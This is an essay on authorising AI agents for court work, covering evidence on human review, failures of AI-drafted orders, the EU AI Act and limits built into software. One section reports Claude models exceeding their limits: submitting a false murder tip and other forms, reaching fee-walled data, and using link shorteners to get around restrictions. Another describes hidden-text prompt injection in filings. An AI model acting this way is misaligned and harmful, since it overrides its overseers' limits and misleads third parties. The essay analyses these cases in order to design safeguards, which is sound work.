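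Reviewers also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. A clerk who once saw the software misread a date may dismiss its next warning that a debt is too old to sue for, even if the warning is right. A regulator who looks only for blind acceptance will push reviewers to reject more advice, both good and bad.

### The Dane County trial

The best evidence on a working court comes from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first hearings. The judge could impose cash bail or release the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. A formula produced a recommendation in every case, but the judge saw it in only 948, chosen at random.

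| | Recommendation not shown (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and formula agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Formula recommended cash bail, judge released | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Formula recommended release, judge imposed cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge and the formula agreed about 70% of the time even when the judge had not seen the formula's recommendation. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't prove that judges are rubber-stamping recommendations, and a court can't interpret its own rate without knowing how often its judges would have agreed without seeing them.

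In Dane County, showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) offers a simple model for interpreting such a change. A judge who already agrees with the recommendation keeps the decision, and one who disagrees switches to the recommendation with probability *J*. If the judge would agree with the recommendation in a share *a* of cases without seeing it, showing it raises agreement to *a* + (1 − *a*) × *J*. In Dane County, *J* is about 0.19, so the judge switched in roughly one in five of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed.

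Random assignment makes it possible to tell whether deferring improved the decisions, despite the selective labels problem. Let M be the share of defendants whom the judge released and who then missed court, B the share who received cash bail, and T the share who would miss court if the judge released everyone. The judge's error rate is M plus the share who received bail but would have come to court if released, which is B − (T − M), so it equals 2M + B − T. T is unknown because the data don't show what defendants who received bail would have done if released. Random assignment makes T about the same in both groups, so it cancels when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's.

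Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was not significantly more accurate with the formula's advice than without it. Human review did protect defendants from the formula's needless harshness, since the judge overruled many of its recommendations for cash bail.

A court that checks only a risk score's average effect on decisions could miss changes in opposite directions. The first analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, used preliminary data and found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. It also found tentative signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

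The trial's results may also not carry over to courts that provide a score in every case, which matters for regulators. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* treats a judge's deference as depending partly on the design of the experiment, such as which cases come with a score. A judge who receives a score every time may gradually stop forming an independent view, while one who receives it in half the cases keeps practising on the other half.

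### Overrides and what they are worth

Studies of other risk tools show similarly small effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. In one laboratory experiment, people who saw an algorithm's advice changed their prediction in 7% of cases. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. There is also evidence that the tools' influence on sentencing falls over time.

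Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which a minority did better than the algorithm they overruled. These judges were much less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. Letting judges overrule the software therefore protects some defendants and harms others, depending on the judge.

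Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this record should calm fears of automation bias, since they find no sign that judges use the tools as a shortcut. That seems right for risk scores, but it is weak reassurance about agents that draft. A judge can overrule a score in a moment but has to write a new draft to overrule a six-page one, and the agent's draft comes with reasons that make its result look sound.

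### Reviewing what a language model produces

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, the Los Angeles study, tested reviewers on this newer kind of output. The 66 law students each reviewed 12 debt cases, some with the software's recommendations and some without. With the software, students were 6.0% more accurate on average across the legal requirements and 25.9% faster. The table gives the share of correct answers on four of the seven requirements.

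| Requirement | Students alone | Software alone | Students with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the creditor wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The students caught most of the software's mistakes, though they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right. They also overruled correct recommendations. On the time limit, the software was wrong 13% of the time and the students using it 12%, so they removed barely more errors than they added. On the requested amount, students using the software did slightly worse than the software alone. Differences this small may be due to chance, but they are far from a two-thirds reduction in errors. A court that wants credit for review should measure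 the net change in errors, not just the errors its staff catch.

Law students new to the work may be worse reviewers than clerks who have handled hundreds of files. But the students may also be better, because they had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, while court attorneys in Los Angeles average four minutes and don't use a standard list.

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan were randomly assigned to three groups. The first group (1,197 judges) received JudgeGPT, a chatbot linked to Pakistani statutes and case law, and training in how to use it. The second (180) received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and the third (182) received only the course. The first group used the chatbot about four times as much as the second. A district with the median share of judges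 from the first group resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%, and appeals fell slightly.

The training also led the judges to make more requests to improve or summarise text and fewer open-ended legal queries, whose answers take longer to verify. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that judges gave the tool substantive work, such as evaluating a decision or drafting the reasoning, in about a fifth of requests. Trained judges were more likely to decide first and then use the tool to write up their reasons.

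Mehmood and colleagues show that judges can work faster with a language model without any visible loss of quality, but they didn't measure how many of the model's errors the judges caught. Appeals are a weak substitute for that count. They also had a model compare about 4,000 opinions for clarity and reasoning, and two lawyers agreed with its preferences 70.6% of the time, close to their 73.0% agreement with each other. Those opinions may not be typical, because the judges had submitted them as coursework.

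### Orders that nobody checked

The two federal orders that judges withdrew in 2025 failed because the review didn't happen. In New Jersey, an intern used ChatGPT for research on a securities case, against the judge's spoken instructions. Neals (2025), the judge, told the federal courts' administrative office that the draft then went onto the public docket before the usual several levels of review. The opposing lawyers found the errors about three weeks later. Grassley (2025), the US senator who questioned the judge, lists misstated outcomes of real cases and quotations that the cited decisions don't contain, errors that could not be caught by checking only that each case existed.

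The other order temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. A law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order. Staff had again posted an early draft, which the judge, Wingate (2025), blamed on "a lapse in human oversight". A second clerk now reviews every draft, and staff attach a printed copy of each cited case.

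Both judges already required review, and in both cases the other side's lawyers noticed the problem. A debtor without a lawyer probably wouldn't have.

In the California case *Campos and Munoz*, a court commissioner approved an order without checking its citations. Two former partners disagreed about visits to their dog, and the woman's declaration cited *Marriage of Twigg*, a nonexistent case she had found in a Reddit article. The commissioner ruled for her and, as is common, told the losing side's lawyer to write up the order. That lawyer included *Twigg* and a second fictitious citation, which the appeal court thought AI had apparently generated, and the commissioner signed the order. On appeal, the woman's lawyer defended *Twigg* as genuine, and later explained that she had assumed the citations were already vetted because they were in the court's record.

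The appeal court's March 2026 opinion, reproduced in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, holds that relying in material part on fictional cases is an abuse of discretion, a ground for overturning an order. The court nevertheless let this order stand because the man's own lawyer had drafted it and never objected. It also fined the woman's lawyer $5,000. Daily Journal's *Citation laundering* explains that each person accepted the citation because the previous person had. A signature on an unread order therefore does harm beyond the case, because it leads the next reader to believe that somebody has checked it.

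A week later the court added a footnote about a gap in California's rules. Under the standard, judges who use generative AI should take reasonable steps to verify its output, but on its face it covers only AI that judges or their staff use. The court considers it equally important to check citations in orders that lawyers submit. A regulator that applies the duty only to the court's own software would not cover those orders.

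Pointing out the error doesn't always help either. In the California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), a mother sought a protective order for her son, and the father's closing brief cited a fictitious case and misstated the legal test. Her lawyer told the trial judge about both mistakes, but the ruling still reproduced that part of the brief almost word for word, including a missing space after a section symbol. The appeal court reversed the ruling and sent the case to a new judge. The opinion doesn't mention AI, and judges were already adopting drafts written by other people long before language models could produce them.

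### How much credit the rules give for review

The European Commission's draft guidelines give human review almost no weight when classifying a system. Under paragraph 70, a system's class depends only on whether its intended purpose is on the AI Act's high-risk list. Having a person check the output doesn't change that purpose, so it doesn't change the class. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. Letting human review lower the class would be circular, because a provider could leave the high-risk class by promising review and so escape the legal duty to make that review possible.

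Under paragraph 71, the type and degree of human involvement can help a provider show that a system qualifies for some of the Act's exemptions. A proofreading tool, for example, qualifies partly because a judge has already written the judgment.

The AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts treats review as the main safeguard and adjusts it to the risk. Its guidance is for courts and lawyers, who use the tools and can control how their own staff work. General monitoring is enough for minimal-risk tasks because errors do little harm and are easy to see. Moderate-risk work needs someone to check each output, because a diligent reviewer will usually find the errors and can correct them. High-risk work also needs a lawyer's judgment, because a mistake can decide someone's rights.

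This is a sensible use of staff time, but it relies most on review for the tasks where review is weakest. A clerk can check a transcript against the recording, but a draft opinion has no similar reference, so the reviewer has to work through the case again. The consortium partly accepts this by excluding some first drafts, but it still relies on a reviewer for other drafted opinions. A regulator could set the tier as the Commission does and add review as the consortium does, provided that tests show the review catches errors.

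### Conditions under which review can work

Checking the software's answer has to be quicker than doing the work without it. The Los Angeles researchers suggest looking for tasks where this is true, and their results fit the idea. The software saved about 30% of the time on questions whose answer could be anywhere in many pages of evidence, such as the last payment date, but only 7% on finding the credit agreement, which is in a predictable place. Checking a decision about whether a tenant had a good reason for a late reply is no quicker than making it, because the reviewer has to weigh the same reasons again.

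Links to the source make checking quick. The Los Angeles software finds quotations and confirms that each one appears in the file before it writes its recommendation. The researchers cite earlier work in which free-form explanations led people to accept more wrong answers, while explanations that let people verify the evidence helped. They also cite an experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting passages of a complaint cut reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

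But links only help a reviewer check what the output contains. In the roof case, every sentence of the summary could link to the transcript, and the summary could still omit the phone call in March. The software could also show the reviewer which parts of the file the summary doesn't cite, so that the reviewer at least skims them.

Where anchoring is a danger, the reviewer should form a view before seeing the software's answer. For a sum of money, the judge can write down a figure before opening the draft. For a yes-or-no question, the screen can hide the recommendation until the clerk has answered. This takes time, so a court might require it for every high-stakes decision and for a random sample of the others. The sample would also show how often staff agree with the software when they haven't seen its answer, the baseline that made it possible to interpret the Dane County results.

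A court can measure reviewers' vigilance by planting errors in some drafts and counting how many they find. If a team catches all of 59 planted errors, the formula for a test with no failures supports a claim that it misses fewer than 5% of errors of that kind. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, including omissions, since a team that finds every invented citation may still overlook a phone call that the draft leaves out. Planting errors also makes them more common than usual, which may make reviewers more alert. It is safest to use drafts based on closed cases, because a missed error then can't reach a litigant.

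Finally, an unfinished review must not count as approval; it should leave the case undecided. In the Los Angeles experiment, the website marked any question a student hadn't reached within ten minutes as satisfied. That was reasonable for an experiment, but in a court it would produce judgments against debtors because reviewers ran out of time.

### Whether thorough review cancels the benefit

For some tasks, a clerk who must check everything behind a draft might as well write it. Reviewing a software draft saves time only if v + e × k × f is less than d, where v is the time to review a draft, e is the share of drafts with an error, k is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, f is the time to fix one, and d is the time the work takes without software.

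In an illustrative example, a clerk needs 20 minutes to write an order unaided and gets 2% of orders wrong. The software gets 5% wrong, and correcting an error takes 15 minutes.

| How the clerk handles 100 orders | Review per order | Errors caught | Total time | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes them unaided | None | None | 33.3 hours | 2 |
| Glances at each draft | 1 minute | 1 of 5 | 1.9 hours | 4 |
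| Checks each draft against linked sources | 6 minutes | 4 of 5 | 11 hours | 1 |
| Checks each draft by searching the whole file | 18 minutes | 4 of 5 | 31 hours | 1 |

Glancing at the drafts saves the most time but doubles the errors. Checking them against linked sources saves two-thirds of the time and halves the errors, while searching the whole file saves only about two hours. The court could also have the clerk note the sum owed before seeing each draft, at three minutes an order, and add five drafts seeded with errors. With both additions, the linked check would take 16.5 hours, half the original time. The table assumes that clerks never spoil a correct draft, though some of the law students did.

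The objection also assumes that the court does the work carefully now. Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 of these default judgment requests a year, which take 2,000 hours at four minutes each. An audit of 188 judgments the court had granted found that 4% should have been refused and 10% should have been for less money. The court had rejected none of the requests in one sample of 92, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment.

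The students averaged roughly 5.8 minutes a case without the software and 4.3 minutes with it, or about 2,900 and 2,100 hours a year at that volume. At those speeds, the software would let the court review cases more fully in nearly the same hours as now, but it would not save time. If managers responded by cutting the four minutes to one, the court would lose the fuller review and probably issue more bad judgments.

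If checking an AI draft takes as long as doing the work without one, the court should instead have the judge write the reasons and the software check them, as suggested for the roof case. If the software then makes an error, the judge loses a few minutes to a false alarm, though a judge who has seen many false alarms may start to ignore correct warnings.

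## Writing the authorisation and building its limits into the software

Once a regulator knows which task to allow, how the agent performed in tests and what kind of review catches its mistakes, the regulator has to write an authorisation for that agent. It states the tasks, conditions, permissions and checks under which the agent may operate. A new clerk given this document would fill its gaps with common sense and ask a colleague before doing anything unusual. An agent may do neither, so each term also needs something to enforce it, such as a program, a person or a test.

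### What the authorisation has to state

The unit of authorisation already covers how the agent works in an ordinary case. The full document also has to deal with what happens when something goes wrong, so it has twelve items:

- Task: what the agent produces and where its part ends. "Prepare a draft order" is a task, and "assist with orders" could mean almost anything.
- Case types: conditions that anyone can check from the file, such as the sum claimed.
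- Admissible inputs: the documents the agent may read. Each extra document helps the agent and gives whoever wrote it a way to influence the result.
- Excluded cases: those that fit the case type but are still unsuitable, for instance because the defendant is a child.
- Tools and permissions: every program the agent can operate, what it may read and change there, and which model version runs it.
- Error limit: one for each kind of serious error, and whether it applies to the agent alone or to the agent and staff together.
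- Review: who checks the output, and with which documents open.
- Hand-over conditions: what makes the agent stop, who takes the case and by when.
- Logging: what the agent read and proposed, and what staff changed.
- Notice to parties: what they learn about the agent's part in their case.
- Route of challenge: how a party can object, how long they have and who decides.
- Expiry: an end date, and the events that end the authorisation sooner.

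The AI Act requires a court to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but a debtor may first hear of an order a year after it was made, when money is taken from their wages. The court should therefore keep the log for as long as anyone can still challenge the order.

The document should also state that the agent may take only the actions it lists. Instructions to software often list what is forbidden instead, which permits anything the drafter forgot to forbid.

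### Why a stated purpose is not enough

Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of the system's purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding such uses in the terms of service does not help if the rest of the marketing promotes them. For example, a vendor might sell "an assistant for every desk in the courthouse" under terms that exclude judicial decisions, while its sales video shows a judge using the product to draft a ruling. Any limits have to be clear, concrete and the same in all the provider's materials.

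The rule fits slightly awkwardly with the Act's definitions. Paragraph 10 distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside that purpose. A vendor could therefore argue that a judge who ignores the terms of service is misusing the product, even if that misuse is foreseeable. The Commission's answer seems to depend on the vendor's whole presentation of the product, so this argument is good if the vendor consistently says "not for rulings", but not if its video shows a ruling.

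Paragraph 12 determines only which legal duties apply to the provider. Neither it nor a vendor's disclaimer, however consistent, stops the product from drafting a ruling. A court's own authorisation can have the same weakness. If a court authorises an agent "for scheduling only" but the agent's account can open and edit every file, the authorisation records the court's intention without restricting what the agent can do.

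### What agents did with written limits

On 9 October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes actions its Claude models took on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. According to the report, Claude had submitted sensitive forms when it should not have, reached data that a site kept behind a fee or an access token, and run commands on a server through a basic software flaw. It had also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

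In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective.

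In another case, the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The Philadelphia failure came from a gap in the instructions, which a more careful drafter could have closed. Persistence is harder to prevent by drafting, because an agent that treats a rule as an obstacle to the task can work around it even if the rule has no gap.

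The report describes examples and doesn't give a rate, so it doesn't show how often a court's agent would misbehave. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. But courts would encounter both failures in ordinary work. If the official register charges a fee for a debtor's address, an agent might take the address from a debt collector's website instead, and the clerk would not see where it came from.

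Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. Many court deadlines are much shorter, so with a similar delay in a court, a person's time to object could run out before anyone noticed the mistake.

Anthropic is changing how it trains its models, and Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that it also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. A court can't retrain the model it buys, so its main safeguard is controlling what the model can access.

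### Building the limits into the software

A court could give an agent general access to its case database and tell it to handle only payment orders, or it could give the agent a single tool that proposes a payment order, with fields for the case number, debtor, sum and interest. With the second arrangement, the agent can't cancel a hearing, however it interprets its instructions, because it has no tool for doing so.

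Some evidence suggests that narrow tools help by themselves. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 as an assistant for medical records. When the model wrote its own requests to the records system, it broke at least one checkable rule in 39% of runs. With eight specific tools instead, it did so in 23%, which is still far too often for a court.

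Read-only access limits the agent's account in the same way. If the account can't change the court's register, the agent can't change it by mistake or because someone tricks it. The agent can save its drafts in a separate holding area for staff to release.

Some limits depend on the facts of the case, so the court can't build them into a tool's design. The court needs a checking program between the agent and the register to enforce these limits. The program uses fixed rules and no language model. When the agent proposes an order, the program might check that the sum is no higher than the amount on the claim form and that the debtor hasn't replied. If either check fails, the program rejects the proposal and returns the reason to the agent.

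The checking program should read the register at the moment it decides. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each request fits the budget, but together they exceed it by $5,000. The same problem could arise in a court if an intake agent recorded a debtor's objection at 10:00 while a drafting agent was finishing an order from a copy of the file made at 9:55. In Sterling's design, the agents can only propose changes. A single checker with access to everything accepts or refuses them one at a time, and adds an entry for each decision to a log that nobody can alter, with the reasons for any refusal.

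Sterling proves mathematically that, whatever the agents propose, the system never enters a state that breaks its rules, even if a model invents things or somebody manipulates it. The proof assumes that the rules are right, and the system will enforce a badly written rule just as strictly as a good one. The proof covers the design, but a program that implements it can still have bugs, so Sterling recommends a second layer of monitoring around each agent.

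The agent also needs a safe state to stop in, because a case's deadlines may keep running after the agent stops. For a payment order, a safe stop means that no order goes out, the debtor's time to object doesn't start, and the case is in a named person's queue with a date for dealing with it. For a request for protection from a violent partner, the same stop could be dangerous, so the agent should alert the duty judge at once. The regulator has to define the safe state separately for each task.

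*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* suggests how to limit the agent before it reaches that point. A program first gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the situation is inside the operational design domain. It then sets how independently the agent may act, which tools it may use and how many steps it may take before somebody checks on it. If conditions get worse, the program narrows those limits or brings in a person. This is a position paper and doesn't measure how well the design works, but a cap on the number of steps is easy to add and would limit the kind of persistence that Anthropic described.

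Proofs of safety tend to leave out the downside of safe stops. Sterling's theorems show that bad things don't happen, but whether good things eventually happen is left for later work. An agent that stopped on every case would satisfy every rule without helping anyone. The deadline for the person who takes over is therefore as much a part of the authorisation as the ban on the agent issuing orders.

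Finally, the court can arrange the work so that the steps nobody can undo come last and are left to a person. Staff can delete a draft, but they can't unsend a letter, and recovering wages that an official has already taken may need a new order. A one-day delay between approval and dispatch would give a late objection time to arrive. Where a person has to confirm a step, the confirmation screen should take the name and sum from the draft order, because if the agent writes the description, the clerk may approve something other than what goes out.

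### How far fixed checks reach

Hong and colleagues measured how many of an agent's rules such checks could enforce. They reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents and found that 85% didn't state their rules precisely enough for anyone to verify them. They also examined the rules for an airline's customer service agent, a voice assistant in a car and the medical records assistant. Fixed checks could enforce 93 of the 126 rules (74%) that applied to the agent's behaviour. Nearly all of those needed only simple checks, such as comparing the customer's identity with the name on the ticket.

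The experiment compared agents that had the rules only in their written instructions with agents that were also subject to the checks. By design, no run with the checks could break an enforceable rule.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
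| Airline service, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The table suggests that restricting an agent does not make it less useful. Hong and colleagues think that when the software refuses an action and gives a reason, the agent can try again in a permitted way instead of finishing with the wrong result. The tests had between 50 and 300 tasks, and the gains for the airline agents could be due to chance. Courts can now buy stronger models than those tested, which presumably break fewer rules, but a regulator still has little reason to accept even a small number of violations that a few lines of ordinary code would prevent.

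The other 26% of rules matter more for courts. Fixed checks couldn't enforce a neutral tone, a ban on inventing information, most instructions to follow steps in a set order, or any rule that depends on common sense. One airline rule barred the agent from offering compensation unless the customer "explicitly asks for it", and no simple program can tell what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues point out that a company could replace this rule with a cruder one that blocks compensation until the customer types the word "compensation".

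An airline can do that with its own policy, but a court can't do it with the law. Many legal rules use words such as "fair", "proportionate" and "good reason", which legislatures often choose so that judges can respond to circumstances nobody foresaw. If the law says that a creditor may recover proportionate costs and a programmer writes "no more than 10% of the debt", the court has a new rule that no legislature or judge adopted. The share of court rules that fixed checks can enforce may therefore be lower than 74%, though nobody seems to have measured it.

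Numerical thresholds can still help if they are used only to stop the agent. A check could send any claim with costs above 10% of the debt to a judge without treating the costs in other claims as proportionate. A second language model could likewise read each file and hand over any that looks unfair, but the files it doesn't hand over shouldn't count as approved. A badly chosen threshold or an unreliable model would then send staff some cases they didn't need to see, and the cases it missed would be no worse off than without it.

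### Text aimed at the AI

Most of what a court's agent reads comes from people who want to win. A human reader expects this and allows for it, but a language model may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. The guidance of 31 October 2025 for judges in England and Wales warns about "white text", which *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025) describes as text hidden in a document so that a computer reads it but a person doesn't see it. The guidance gives this as another reason why judges are personally responsible for everything they put their name to.

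That tells judges who answers for the result, but it doesn't help them find the hidden text. A judge could read every page of a filing and still not know why the software's summary favours one side. Software can compare the words a page displays with the words the file contains, and hand any document where they differ to a person. Many differences will be innocent, because scanned documents often contain a faulty computer-made transcript. A hand-over therefore shouldn't imply that the party cheated.

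Fixed checks resist this kind of manipulation because they don't interpret prose. A hidden sentence might lead the model to double the debt in an order, but a program that compares the sum with the claim form will block it. Hong and colleagues also ran the medical records test with simulated users who tried to make the agent break a rule. Even with the eight specific tools, GPT-5 broke an enforceable rule in 62% of those runs. The users did this through conversation rather than hidden text, so the figure is only a rough guide to what a hostile filing could do. The checks also protect only what they cover. A summary has no field to compare with a form, so an agent that summarises the parties' documents is more exposed than one that fills in an order.

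### A draft authorisation for orders for payment

An order for payment looks like a good first task for an agent, since the debt is undisputed and the order mostly repeats the claim. But the drafting software will probably still fall into the EU's strictest permitted class. *Arrest in zaak C-618/10* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2012) describes a Spanish procedure in which a creditor with documents to support the debt could claim up to €30,000. The debtor then had 20 days to pay or object. The draft below is for an imaginary court with a similar procedure.

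| Item | Draft term | What holds the agent to it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Prepare a draft order and cover letter; never issue one | The account can write only to a holding area |
| Case types | A fixed sum of up to €5,000 under a written contract, claimed on the standard form | A check on the form's fields |
| Admissible inputs | The claim form, contract, invoices and record of incoming post | The agent can open only these documents |
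| Excluded cases | The debtor has replied, is under 18, has a guardian or lives abroad; consumer contracts whose terms a judge hasn't cleared | Checks on the court's registers, and a box that only a judge can tick |
| Tools and permissions | Read the inputs, look up an address, propose a draft; one named model version | The agent has no other tools |
| Error limit | Wrong sum in under 1% of drafts, and wrong person or address in under 1%, both before review | Tests of adequate size |
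| Review | A clerk works out the sum from the contract, then compares it with the draft | The screen hides the draft until the clerk enters a figure |
| Hand-over | Any check refuses the draft twice, or a document contains hidden text; a named clerk acts within five working days | The checking program, and an alert to a supervisor on the sixth day |
| Logging | Every document read, proposal, refusal and change by staff, until nobody can challenge the order | A log that accepts only new entries |
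| Notice | The order says that AI drafted it, who checked it and how to object | A fixed text that the agent can't edit |
| Challenge | An objection within 20 days of delivery, free and without reasons; a judge considers late ones | Any objection blocks enforcement |
| Expiry | Twelve months, or sooner if the model, the form or the law changes | The software refuses new cases |

Software enforces most of these terms. It can require the clerk to enter a figure before opening the draft, but it can't ensure that the clerk has read the contract, and it can't measure the agent's error rate unless people mark the answers.

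### A disputed debt, a wrong address and a vulnerable debtor

Suppose the builder from the roof case asks for an order for payment, and the customer writes back, "I'm not paying until the roof is fixed." The draft handles this well, because any reply removes the case from the agent.

The weak point is how the court handles its post. If her letter is still in a tray, or somebody has scanned it into the wrong file, the record shows no reply and the order passes every check. The draft therefore needs another term: no order leaves the court until staff have entered all post received up to that day and matched each item to a case.

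The builder may also have attached the e-mails in which the debtor complained about the leak. The agent can't open them, since they aren't on the list of inputs. Adding them would let the agent read free text that the builder selected. It is probably better to leave them out, because the procedure already relies on the debtor to object. Relying on her is acceptable only if the order reaches her.

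A wrong address is therefore the more serious problem. Suppose the court sends out 10,000 orders a year and 3% go to old addresses. All 300 may state the right name, sum and interest, in which case a reviewer who compares them with the contract will approve them. The debtors don't object because they don't know about the orders, and the court treats their silence as agreement. The European Commission does not class software as high-risk if it only searches for delivery addresses and sends documents. The strict duties therefore apply to the drafting, which the clerk can check, but not to the address search and dispatch, which determine whether the debtor learns of the order.

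The draft sets an error limit for addresses, which the software in the Los Angeles study would have exceeded by a wide margin. The court should also check the address the creditor gives for the debtor against a population register where one exists, refer any mismatch to a person, and allow no order to be enforced without proof of delivery. A former flatmate could still sign for the letter, so a late objection should stop enforcement on the day it arrives, without waiting for a judge to read it.

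The third debtor is an 82-year-old man with dementia who puts the order in a drawer with his other post. The address is right, the delivery is proven and he doesn't reply, so his case looks exactly like the undisputed debts the procedure is for. The exclusion for people with a guardian doesn't cover him, because nobody has applied for one. "Vulnerable" is another word that fixed checks can't express, and nothing in the file would let a language model detect that he is vulnerable.

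A program can count from the court's own records how many orders it has issued against the same person, a pattern that a clerk working through single files would probably miss. Four orders in two months for different creditors might mean illness, fraud by a relative or ordinary money trouble. The count doesn't show which, but it can prompt a clerk to telephone. This seems better than asking creditors to report whether a customer is vulnerable, which would put sensitive health information into the file on the word of the person suing.

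A clerk who spends four minutes on each of these orders wouldn't notice the man's illness either, so the agent doesn't leave him much worse off. No wording in the authorisation will protect him unless the court has an official speak to every silent debtor before taking wages or goods, which it could do with some of the time it saves.

### A consumer contract that nobody disputes

Joaquín Calderón Camino borrowed €30,000 from a Spanish bank to buy a car, at 7.95% interest and 29% on late payments. When he fell behind, the bank asked for an order for payment of €29,381.95. He hadn't complained about the 29% rate, but the first court found it unfair on its own initiative and cut it to 19%. The bank objected that Spanish law didn't allow this.

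Housing Rights Watch's *Case C-618/10 Banco Español de Crédito SA v Joaquín Calderón Camino* covers a 2012 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on unfair contract terms. Under EU law, the Court ruled, a court that receives an application for an order for payment must be able to assess, without being asked, whether a term on late interest is unfair. It must be able to do this from the start of the case if it already has the legal and factual information it needs. A court may therefore need to make a legal judgment before ordering someone to pay a debt, even when the debt is undisputed.

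An agent without the exclusion for consumer contracts would have got this wrong without making a factual error. The contract and the claim form both show 29%, the debtor hasn't replied and the arithmetic is correct. The order would also pass tests that compare it with the contract.

The Court's instruction to the Spanish judges also rules out a software check that lowers any excessive interest rate to a maximum. Agence Europe's *National court cannot revise content of unfair clause in contract* (2012) reports that a court which finds a term unfair may not rewrite it and can only set it aside. Suppose a consumer owes €2,000 that is a year overdue, and the contract charges late interest at 29%, which is €580. A check that lowered the rate to 19% would still charge €380, whereas setting the term aside would reduce the contract's late interest to zero.

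A person is also needed after the finding. *In case of unfairness* (2013), a note on the Hungarian case Banif Plus Bank, reports that a court that finds a term unfair on its own initiative need not wait for the consumer to ask for it to be declared invalid. Before declaring it invalid, the court must normally inform both sides and let them comment. An agent could send the notices, but a person has to weigh the replies.

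Leaving the question until the bank enforces the order is also risky. In *Finanmadrid EFC* (2016), which concerned a payment order already at the enforcement stage, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the enforcing court must be able to examine the terms if whoever issued the order had no power to do so. A court that let an agent and a clerk handle everything up to enforcement would therefore only postpone the judge's work to a point when an official may be about to take the debtor's wages.

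As a precaution, the draft excludes consumer contracts until a judge has cleared the terms. Large lenders use the same printed contract thousands of times, so a judge could examine it once. A program could then compare each new contract with the cleared version word by word and pass any that differ to a judge. If judges had to read every contract, the agent would save little work, because many payment orders concern consumers.

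This shortcut has two problems. Under EU law, courts assess a term's fairness in light of the circumstances in which the parties made the contract, so a term that is usually acceptable may be unfair to a borrower whom a salesman misled. The judge would also be clearing a contract that affects thousands of people without hearing a consumer's lawyer. The clearance should therefore be public and provisional, and lapse as soon as any court finds one of the terms unfair. The program that matched the contracts can then list every pending claim and unpaid order that relies on that term, so a judge can reopen them without waiting for the debtors to ask.

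## Trying agents out and redrawing the boundary as they change

An agent that has passed its tests and been authorised has still never handled a live case. Courts can introduce it in stages, each exposing litigants to slightly more risk than the last, and state the conditions for advancing to the next stage or returning to an earlier one. They then need to revise the authorisation regularly, because the software, the law and the caseload keep changing after the tests end.

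### Four stages of entry

| Stage | What the agent does | What lets it move on | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed test | Processes files from finished cases | It meets every error limit on files that nobody used to adjust it | A new model version, tool or kind of input |
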